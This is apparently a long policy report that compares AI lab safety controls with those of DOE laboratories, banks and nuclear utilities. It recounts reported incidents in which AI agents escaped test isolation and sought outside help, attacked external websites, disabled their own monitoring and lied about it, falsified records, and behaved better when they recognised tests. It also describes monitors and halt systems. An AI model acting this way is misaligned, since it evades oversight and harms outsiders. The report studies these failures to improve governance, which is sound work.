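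On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider halt. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI attributed the halt to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting that framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

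The next incident happened on 20 September. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, in an environment that was supposed to have no connection to the live internet. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) draws on OpenAI's incident report to describe how the model found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The model sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more. It used 14 to pass on clues about the author and four to ask for help browsing the web or escaping by a different route.

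OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were pressing for AI "kill switches" at the time.

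Before the run, OpenAI's staff had written a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second was only partly true. The monitor caught this run, but a search of the logs found other internet requests that it had treated as less serious than they were, sometimes because the model had received no useful reply. Staff had also set another detector to ignore the environment where the run took place. A reviewer could have found that exclusion beforehand by checking the detector's settings against the safety case.

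OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This halt was much better targeted than the 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos. The company also abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh training run. This was sensible, because the model's training had already penalised this behaviour and the penalty had evidently not worked.

### Controls from research to release

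OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI says that at the research stage it can't yet rely on alignment alone, meaning on having trained the model to behave as intended. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the containment to find gaps. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between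 tasks that should have been isolated. Failures of the last two kinds had occurred in the summer and in September, so the tests were clearly covering real weaknesses.

A central system can now halt any model running in the research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop output if the system itself fails. The halt takes effect in the shared computing system, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into an experiment.

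But the 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic system triggers the stop. In September, most of the delay came earlier, while staff were confused about what should have happened. OpenAI says jobs now stop automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, which would avoid that delay. But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so the company will need to test the new mechanism regularly. Alarms failed in a drill at the Los Alamos plutonium building even after three years of preparation for restart.

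OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, eight days after the incident. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines are described in a Chinese news article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- A second member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
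- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.
- The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.
- The senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

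The dissent report is probably the most useful of these, because it makes finding faults somebody's job. It would be even more useful if its writer came from another team. Performance reviews could help or hurt, because they give a leader a reason to take care but also a reason to argue that an incident was minor. DOE's contractors had the same reason to play down incidents when their ratings determined how much attention they got.

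Once a model is deployed internally, staff can use it for ordinary work outside the isolated environment. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model may then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test for Astra before wider use by staff. Some of the tests replay records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI also normally requires employees who use its coding agent to have an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them.

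Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. After release, the company also investigates users, which can reveal misuse spread across several accounts.

### The match with laboratory controls

| OpenAI's control | Closest laboratory counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review before each new stage | Readiness review | OpenAI authorises itself |
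| Safety case for a training run | Safety basis, or the hazard analysis of a task | DOE approves the safety basis of a nuclear facility; OpenAI's own leaders approve the safety case |
| Plan to pause runs if the safety case turns out to be wrong | Duty to make a nuclear facility safe and notify DOE | OpenAI's plan is voluntary |
| Training without internet access | Sealed cabinets and rooms | A virus does not search for gaps in a cabinet |
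| Central halt system | Stop-work order | OpenAI's is much faster and can stop a single job |
| Automatic pause if nobody answers an alert | Door interlock on a laser | An interlock responds to the hazard, whether or not staff are paying attention |
| Published incident cases | Occurrence reports | OpenAI chooses which cases to publish |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | None | |
| Attacks on the containment by the strongest models | None | |

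Laboratories check their cabinets for leaks, but they have nothing that can look for a way out and report what it found. Their experiments also produce no written reasoning that could reveal intentions, as a model's can. OpenAI says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and it tests for this during training and before release. The July agents left a great deal of incriminating reasoning, which helped METR's investigators, but they also tried to falsify their own records, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such evidence.

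The biggest gap is that OpenAI has no counterpart to DOE's site offices or the Board's resident inspectors, who see hazardous work without an invitation. When the high-temperature plutonium work at Los Alamos restarted in 2016, a federal team found a fault that the contractor's reviewers had missed. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October on its own authority. Zinner asked whether outside auditors should see the evidence before a lab decides to restart, and the Los Alamos case is a good argument that they should.

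### Published incidents and a shelved model

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website and took data. On 20 October, the company described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

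Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company also says it searches for incidents instead of waiting for staff to raise them. This is better in one way than DOE's system, which left the first judgment to the manager of the facility where the accident happened. But DOE sites reported under common criteria, so outsiders could at least count and compare the reports. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 19 cases are nearly all of the serious ones or a small sample.

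Notifying the victims has been slow in at least one case. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wrote that month that the law should require prompt written notice to affected parties.

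Anthropic and Meta also disclosed autonomous hacks by their models over the summer. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) noted that only the OpenAI incident involved a model escaping from a closed test. In the others, developers had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best evidence that its reviews can stop a release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Cancelling a release is expensive for a company with close rivals, so the standards evidently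 had some influence despite schedule pressure. However, the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and one cancellation is little evidence of what the company would do if the next model had also failed.

### What outsiders have checked

METR's investigation is the strongest outside evidence about the July attack, and Wijk and colleagues were frank about its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

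They also acknowledged that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions. A safety officer who relies on a professor's goodwill has the same difficulty. A reader commenting on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US crash investigators have.

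OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The independent investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims or planned fixes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's report listed some good practical steps but reflected very little on the company's decisions and safety culture. If he is right, OpenAI did not go as far as the Los Alamos laser investigators, who named management's failure to monitor the scientist as the primary cause.

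In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring. For most of the other new controls, including the 35-second halt, the offline environment and the quality of the safety cases, the public evidence is OpenAI's own description.

### Safety levels at Anthropic and reviews at Google DeepMind

Anthropic borrowed from laboratories more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little more help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited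 degree. Anthropic did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model. It also promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

Anthropic's safety levels at first described both the model and the precautions. Biologists separate the two, using risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for precautions. Anthropic made a similar separation in 2024, when it began to use capability thresholds for models and kept the safety levels for safeguards. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards to a model for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

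The comparison is weakest at the highest safety levels. Virologists had handled lethal viruses before they wrote the rules for the highest containment, while Anthropic had to plan for models that nobody had built. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, arguing that a careful developer who stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Biosafety committees don't have this problem with competitors, because a university has to follow the NIH Guidelines even if a rival ignores them.

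Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind conducts these reviews itself, as OpenAI does with its own.

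## Research institutions, banks and nuclear utilities compared as models for AI labs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves whether their safety reviews are good enough. A large bank or a nuclear utility also has to satisfy government supervisors, so people who want stricter control of AI labs often suggest using one of them as a model. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy (DOE) came close to handing safety oversight of its own laboratories to outside regulators, and ran trials of the arrangement.

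### How a large bank controls risk

Large US banks divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defense", which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. Traders and lenders are in the front line and have to manage the risks they take. Independent risk managers set limits for them. The risk managers have their own chief with direct access to the board of directors, which makes it easier for them to refuse a profitable deal. Internal auditors report to the board.

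The detailed standards come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025).

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks, PolicyRisk reports. Regulators can also limit a bank's growth and fine or ban its executives. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing for more than seven years. The OCC fined the bank's former chief executive $17.5 million and banned him from banking.

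Banks have separate guidance for the mathematical models they use in lending and trading. People who did not build a model check whether its theory is sound, then compare its predictions with what happened. Regulators replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and sets no enforceable standards (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise weak model management if it leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

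An AI lab would have trouble using the bank's method. A bank can compare the defaults its credit model predicted with thousands of real ones, but an AI lab that predicts a very low chance of catastrophe has no such record.

### How a nuclear utility controls risk

A nuclear licence covers a particular reactor at a particular site. It includes technical specifications, which turn the safety analysis into limits operators can check. For example, if one of two emergency generators breaks down, operators at many plants have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting down the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every plant, and they choose what to look at.

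Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often each kind of accident would happen. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 30 years, both generators then fail in one case out of 500, and staff fail to restore power soon enough in one case out of five. Multiplying these gives one meltdown in 75,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences they can think of and compare the total with the NRC's benchmark of about one in 10,000 years.

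The chance that both generators fail is difficult to estimate because the same bad fuel could stop both. If each fails one time in 50, multiplying gives one time in 2,500, but the real chance may be several times higher. An estimate for OpenAI's July tests would have been wrong in the same way if it had treated every agent as isolated.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which organises the reviews by staff from other plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades confidential, but the plant's chief executive sees them and the industry's insurer takes them into account. The utilities have a strong reason to cooperate, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

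### The three models on the five questions

| | Research institutions | Banks | Nuclear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they catch hazards nobody listed? | Sometimes, if someone at the bench notices a change | Rarely, since limits cover known kinds of loss | Rarely outside the analysed design |
| Who can stop the work? | Many people on paper, fewer in practice | Risk managers, executives and regulators | Operators, who must stop at set limits, and the NRC |
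| Do failures become known outside? | Unevenly | Regulators learn a lot, the public much less | Event reports are public, INPO's grades are not |
| Do they hold under schedule pressure? | Often not | Often not when profits are high | Usually, with some serious exceptions |
| Do staff follow the rules? | Best when they helped write them | Limits are easy to check, sales practices less so | Mostly, because the work repeats |

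Nuclear utilities have the clearest rules for stopping. An operator with a broken generator can shut down the reactor without proving that it is in danger or persuading a manager who wants to keep selling electricity. A researcher who wants to stop an experiment often has only a suspicion, and may have to convince the person who needs the results.

A limit works only if someone has recognised the hazard and reports it honestly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin lining. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC later proposed a fine of over $5 million, partly because the company had given it incomplete and inaccurate information, as GAO noted in 2008. The inspectors on site had also missed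 the damage.

Of the three, banks are the worst model for public learning. Examiners keep their findings confidential because news of a weakness could make depositors withdraw their money. AI labs have no depositors, so this reason for secrecy does not apply to them, although they should not publish their security flaws before fixing them.

### The trials of outside regulation at DOE laboratories

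DOE and its predecessors have regulated their own nuclear and worker safety since 1946. In 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of worker safety. An advisory committee concluded in 1995 that contamination at DOE's sites was clear evidence that "self-regulation has failed", and the next year DOE set a ten-year timetable for ending self-regulation. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to run trials of outside regulation first.

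From late 1997, the NRC tested its rules at three sites where it had no power to enforce them: Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a basin for spent nuclear fuel at Savannah River. None was a weapons facility. The workplace safety agency OSHA joined the tests at Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

Dicus (1999), the NRC's chairman, told Congress in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* that the sites would need few changes and that DOE's requirements generally produced comparable safety "when adhered to". Jones (1999), testifying for GAO in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, said the NRC could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge facility immediately. OSHA was more critical. It found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, and calculated that it would have fined the site $75,000.

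The trials are much better evidence that outsiders could regulate the laboratories without stopping the research than that outside regulation improves safety. Jones argued that they showed an improvement, but they could not, because nobody compared accidents with and without outside regulation. OSHA also said its findings were typical of commercial workplaces of similar size, which it had been regulating for decades.

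DOE and the NRC disagreed mainly about cost. DOE estimated that the change would cost $7 million to $23 million at the three sites, and perhaps $75 million more at Berkeley. The $75 million, a figure from a 1992 report, was for dismantling two old accelerators, which Berkeley already planned to do. By 1999 Berkeley expected to spend about half as much. The NRC had also told DOE that it would probably let Berkeley take its time. Jones therefore had good reason to call DOE's estimates inflated.

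### Why DOE kept regulating itself

In February 1999 the new Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan. He wrote that the trials had not shown many of the expected benefits and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them. He also worried that the NRC might not grant exemptions for DOE's unusual facilities.

DOE could cite one bad experience with outside regulation, at two uranium enrichment plants. The cost of moving them to it rose from an estimated $60 million to $336 million, and the change took four years, according to DOE's *Implementation Plan for External Regulation of Non-Defense Science Laboratories* (2002). But these were large, old production plants, so they are a poor guide to the cost at a physics laboratory.

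Congress asked about the ten science laboratories again in 2001. The NRC estimated that it would need about 22 staff to regulate all ten, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002). That total included five for Oak Ridge and a fifth of a position for each of the six simplest sites. The directors of six laboratories, which accounted for nearly 90 percent of the ten laboratories' budget, told GAO that they supported outside regulation if they held the licence and DOE substantially reduced its safety oversight.

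The savings from outside regulation depended more on whether DOE reduced its own oversight than on the regulators' fees. In 2002 DOE spent about $8.6 million overseeing safety at the ten laboratories, while the NRC and OSHA together expected to need $6.9 million a year. The contractors spent $136.7 million, partly on answering DOE's requests for information. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) estimated that outside regulation could save DOE and its contractors up to $41 million a year if DOE reduced its oversight, but could raise their costs by about $5 million if it did not.

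DiNunno (2002), in *Regulation of Nuclear Safety of DOE Nuclear Facilities*, made the fullest case against the change. The former Board member feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use licensing hearings to delay the weapons programme. He also argued that DOE's safety record was good and that outside regulators would cost more without making anyone safer. His figures only partly support his argument. DOE as a whole had far fewer recordable injuries and illnesses than private industry, but its science laboratories had between 2.0 and 4.25 for every 100 full-time workers, while private research and testing laboratories, which OSHA regulates, averaged 2.0. The figures cover different kinds of work and different years, so they do not show that OSHA regulation caused the difference.

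In its 2002 plan, DOE conceded that outside regulation "may well be the direction that the Department should take", but asked for a trial at two laboratories first. The NRC audited all ten laboratories and repeated in 2004 that it could regulate them under its existing system. Congress never made the change. Four years later, DOE's safety office still argued that the NRC's approach might not suit "one-of-a-kind facilities", and cited the Davis-Besse nuclear plant as proof that outside regulators fail too.

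Richardson's cost argument was weak for the science laboratories but stronger for DOE as a whole, since a working group had estimated in 1996 that the NRC would need 1,000 to 1,600 more employees to cover DOE's nuclear facilities. An AI lab has no DOE office overseeing it, so an outside regulator would not create the double oversight that the directors feared. The lab could still face overlapping demands from different governments.

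### The case for regulating AI labs like banks or utilities

An outside supervisor does not need the experiment to succeed. NRC staff advised DOE for more than three years on a radioactive waste treatment plant at Hanford, and noticed that cost and schedule were influencing DOE's safety reviews. People inside a project can find such influence hard to see or risky to mention.

Supervisors also need the power to enforce their decisions. The Board can only advise DOE. By 2008, DOE had accepted all of its recommendations, but some took up to 11 years to complete, and 10 of the 19 made since 1995 were still open. An AI lab could train many new models in the time DOE took to act on some of this advice.

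Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked at seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that government-enforced standards would protect AI models best but burden companies most. An industry-run certification scheme would probably have weaker standards, though companies might follow them more willingly because they had helped write them. The study was about protecting models from theft and misuse, so the ranking might differ for research accidents.

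The power to punish is not enough if supervisors hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. A regulator of AI labs would need fixed deadlines for correcting serious faults, with automatic restrictions on companies that missed them. Nuclear plants have a deadline of this kind, 72 hours, for repairing a broken backup generator.

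Holding executives personally responsible would give them a reason to listen to their safety staff. It could also encourage them to hide incidents, so a regulator could reserve bans and large fines for those who concealed a problem or ignored a warning.

### The case for the research model

An AI lab's methods may change within months, so a regulator's detailed rules for training would probably be out of date by the time they took effect. DOE's approach of standardising how people assess new work would probably last longer. DiNunno similarly argued that "one size fits all" requirements did not suit DOE's varied facilities.

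The trials weaken this argument as a reason for self-regulation. The NRC already licenses universities and hospitals that do varied work with radioactive material. Under its broadest licences, it approves an institution's radiation safety committee and procedures, and the committee then approves each use. The government therefore does not have to understand every experiment, but it can inspect the committee's work and withdraw the licence.

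AI labs should also want reviewers who know the daily work as well as the health physicists at Eastern University did, but they could combine that knowledge with outside supervision. A bank examiner, for example, can learn a lot about a bank by working there every day while still being employed by the government.

Graded control is probably the best part of the research model, because it would let AI labs do small training runs without the paperwork required of a nuclear utility. But a lab that grades its own work can avoid stricter controls by choosing a low grade, so an outsider should at least check a sample of the low grades.

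### Which model current AI rules follow

Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. Three of the main sets of rules borrow mostly from banks and research institutions.

The White House accord of September 2026 is closest to the bank model. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The safety teams resemble a bank's risk managers. But the commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired by the company is less independent than a government examiner. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without knowing which standards to apply. DOE's cleanup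 offices had the same problem when they judged contractors' self-assessments without criteria.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is more like the rules for research laboratories. It makes a large developer write and publish its own safety framework, much as OSHA makes a university write its own chemical hygiene plan, and the developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and covers some risks from internal use. However, nobody has to approve the framework, whereas DOE approves its contractors' safety systems.

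The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, closely resembles the three lines of defence. Companies that sign it give separate people responsibility for managing risks, monitoring them and checking that the process works. The executive in charge of monitoring cannot also run research or product development. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their riskiest models and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding and allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

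None of the three requires a licence before training, fixed operating limits or government inspectors on site, so the nuclear model has had little influence. A nuclear-style licence would also need reliable tests to set its limits. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release testing had become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested.

### One model for research and another for products?

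AI labs could manage safety as research institutions do while they develop a system, and as banks or nuclear utilities do once they sell it. A training experiment may happen only once, but a released system does the same kinds of tasks millions of times, so the company can measure how often it fails and a regulator can set limits on the failures.

US nuclear law already distinguishes research reactors from power reactors. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate research reactors as lightly as safety allows, so that universities can do varied work with them. These reactors still need a licence. Most are far smaller than power reactors, so an accident would do much less damage.

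AI research does not have that advantage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with their usual safeguards reduced, and a released model would probably have been less dangerous. Governments that supervised only products would have missed the year's most serious incident. Internal deployment is also hard to classify, because staff use the model for ordinary work before it becomes a product.

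The split between research and products would therefore work better if outsiders supervised both, in different ways. For research, a regulator could license the AI lab's system for reviewing experiments, as the NRC does for radioactive materials, and add a few fixed limits, such as no live internet access for the riskiest training runs. The AI lab's own reviewers would approve each run, and inspectors could attend. For products, the regulator could require set tests before release, validation by people outside the development team, and reports of failure rates.

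A company might call a product "research" to get more freedom. To prevent this, the regulator could base the rules on what a model can do and which systems it can reach. Internal deployment would then come under the product rules as soon as a model could act on live systems. DOE similarly ranks nuclear buildings by the material inside rather than by the purpose of the work.

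## Where the comparison between laboratories and AI labs breaks down

DOE can rank a building by its contents because its contractors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities that directly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that researchers regularly pointed out such differences. Hatz still considered the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison with laboratories is useful for the same reason. Six differences matter because each makes particular laboratory controls less effective at AI labs, and some weaken controls borrowed from banks and nuclear utilities even more.

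### Weighing plutonium and testing a model

International nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that AI has no equivalent, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A tester may need to match a model's skill to find out what it can do, whereas a nuclear inspector can take measurements without being as skilled as the plant's engineers.

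A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are also harder to contain than plutonium because they are a file that can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission requires with how cheaply models spread once someone releases the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights, which lets a person with moderate skill use a model without paying the huge cost of training it. A stop-work order at an AI lab would not prevent people from using a copy that had already left the lab.

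Of the laboratory practices, DOE's hazard categories transfer worst to AI labs, because they depend on dividing a known quantity by a threshold. Nuclear licensing probably transfers even less well, because so many of its limits are quantities that an instrument can read. The banking model transfers better, because banks have always worked with estimates and with records that someone could copy.

Biologists have long managed hazards that copy themselves, and their methods are a useful model for setting precautions under uncertainty. A few virus particles can become billions, so a biosafety committee considers the type of organism rather than the amount, and the scientists at Asilomar agreed on containment before anyone had measured the risk. Biosafety is a less useful model for escapes, because a virus needs living hosts and an outbreak can die out, while a stolen file of model weights will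 work as well in ten years as it does today.

The biologists also used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The closest equivalent for a model may be removing dangerous material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kept models from learning about biological threats, though filtering makes errors and is hard at scale. Filtering would probably not work for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill AI labs want their models to have.

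The main proposal for replacing the scale is to measure computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Like DOE's inventory thresholds, it is a rough stand-in for danger that can be calculated before the work starts. The chips are also relatively easy to trace. Belfield wrote that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count.

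### Agents as both worker and hazard

Integrated Safety Management assumes that the worker and the hazard are separate. The worker stays within the controls and stops work if something looks wrong, as technicians at Pantex have done to avoid accidents. When an AI agent carries out the experiment, it is both the worker and a possible source of harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 continued the attack after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was outside their tasks.

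Agents are also starting to take over the scientist's role. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes machines that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, and revise their beliefs based on the results. An early one, Adam, used laboratory robots to make discoveries about yeast genes. King warns that such systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

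King also argues that science suits machines because "nature is honest", meaning that experiments may be noisy but the physical world does not try to deceive the person studying it. Hazard analysis relies on the same assumption. Acid and oil produce gas whether or not an inspector is in the room, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Rost cites evidence that models can recognise tests with up to 80 percent accuracy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, recognises four in five tests, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Its testers would see misbehaviour in only 1 percent of tests.

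This weakens controls that depend on watching a demonstration, such as readiness reviews, and controls that depend on the worker's honesty, such as incident reports. It also removes the person at the bench who might notice that an experiment has changed.

People behave differently under inspection too. Factory managers and university researchers tidied up before visits, and Eastern University's health physicists got around this by visiting often. An AI lab can go further by recording everything an agent does and running the same agent from the same starting point a thousand times. But a company can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and they may all have the same fault. Bengio and colleagues say that tools for detecting signs of deception inside a model are not yet reliable.

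This difference probably weakens the bank model least. A bank keeps its risk managers and auditors separate from its traders partly because a trader may hide losses. A nuclear utility relies much more on operators who follow procedures in good faith, so the difference weakens the nuclear model about as much as the laboratory model.

Proposals for automated laboratories place safety controls in the equipment rather than in the agent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that DNA printers should refuse to run without a signed digital authorisation from a certified source. If software predicted that a requested compound would be too toxic, the system would cancel the order and refer it to people. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes automated biology laboratories that suspend work when contamination readings pass a set level. Both approaches follow DOE's usual preference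 for engineered safeguards over rules. In an AI lab, the safeguards would also have to withstand an AI agent that looks for gaps in them.

### Harm to staff and harm to outsiders

An accident in a laboratory usually hurts the person at the bench first, so researchers have a reason to be careful and the institution learns that something is wrong. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, thought that ordinary laboratory rules worked very well for risks to staff and the local community, but were not enough for research with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies, which may invest too little in safety because much of the harm would fall on other people.

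Holding principal investigators responsible and reporting incidents both work less well in AI labs, because the people affected by an incident may not know it happened. A student burned in a laboratory knows it, but the Australian government did not learn for months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal.

But self-interest has been a poor safeguard in laboratories as well, because people who underestimate a danger tend to underestimate the risk to themselves too. The scientist in the Los Alamos laser accident wore no eye protection himself, and the student at Texas Tech had taken off his goggles.

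Some laboratories also endanger outsiders. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at the Pirbright laboratories in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. Farquhar and colleagues report that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food. AI labs therefore resemble virus laboratories more than chemistry laboratories in the risk they pose to outsiders, but virology had not solved that problem either. Governments designed bank supervision and nuclear licensing largely to protect depositors and neighbours, so those models address harm to outsiders better.

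Farquhar and colleagues proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of the research. An experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage would cost an extra $1 million. An insurer or a public body would set the price, and funders would then judge whether the science was worth the full cost. To avoid discouraging labs from reporting accidents, the government could forbid insurers to raise premiums after a recent one.

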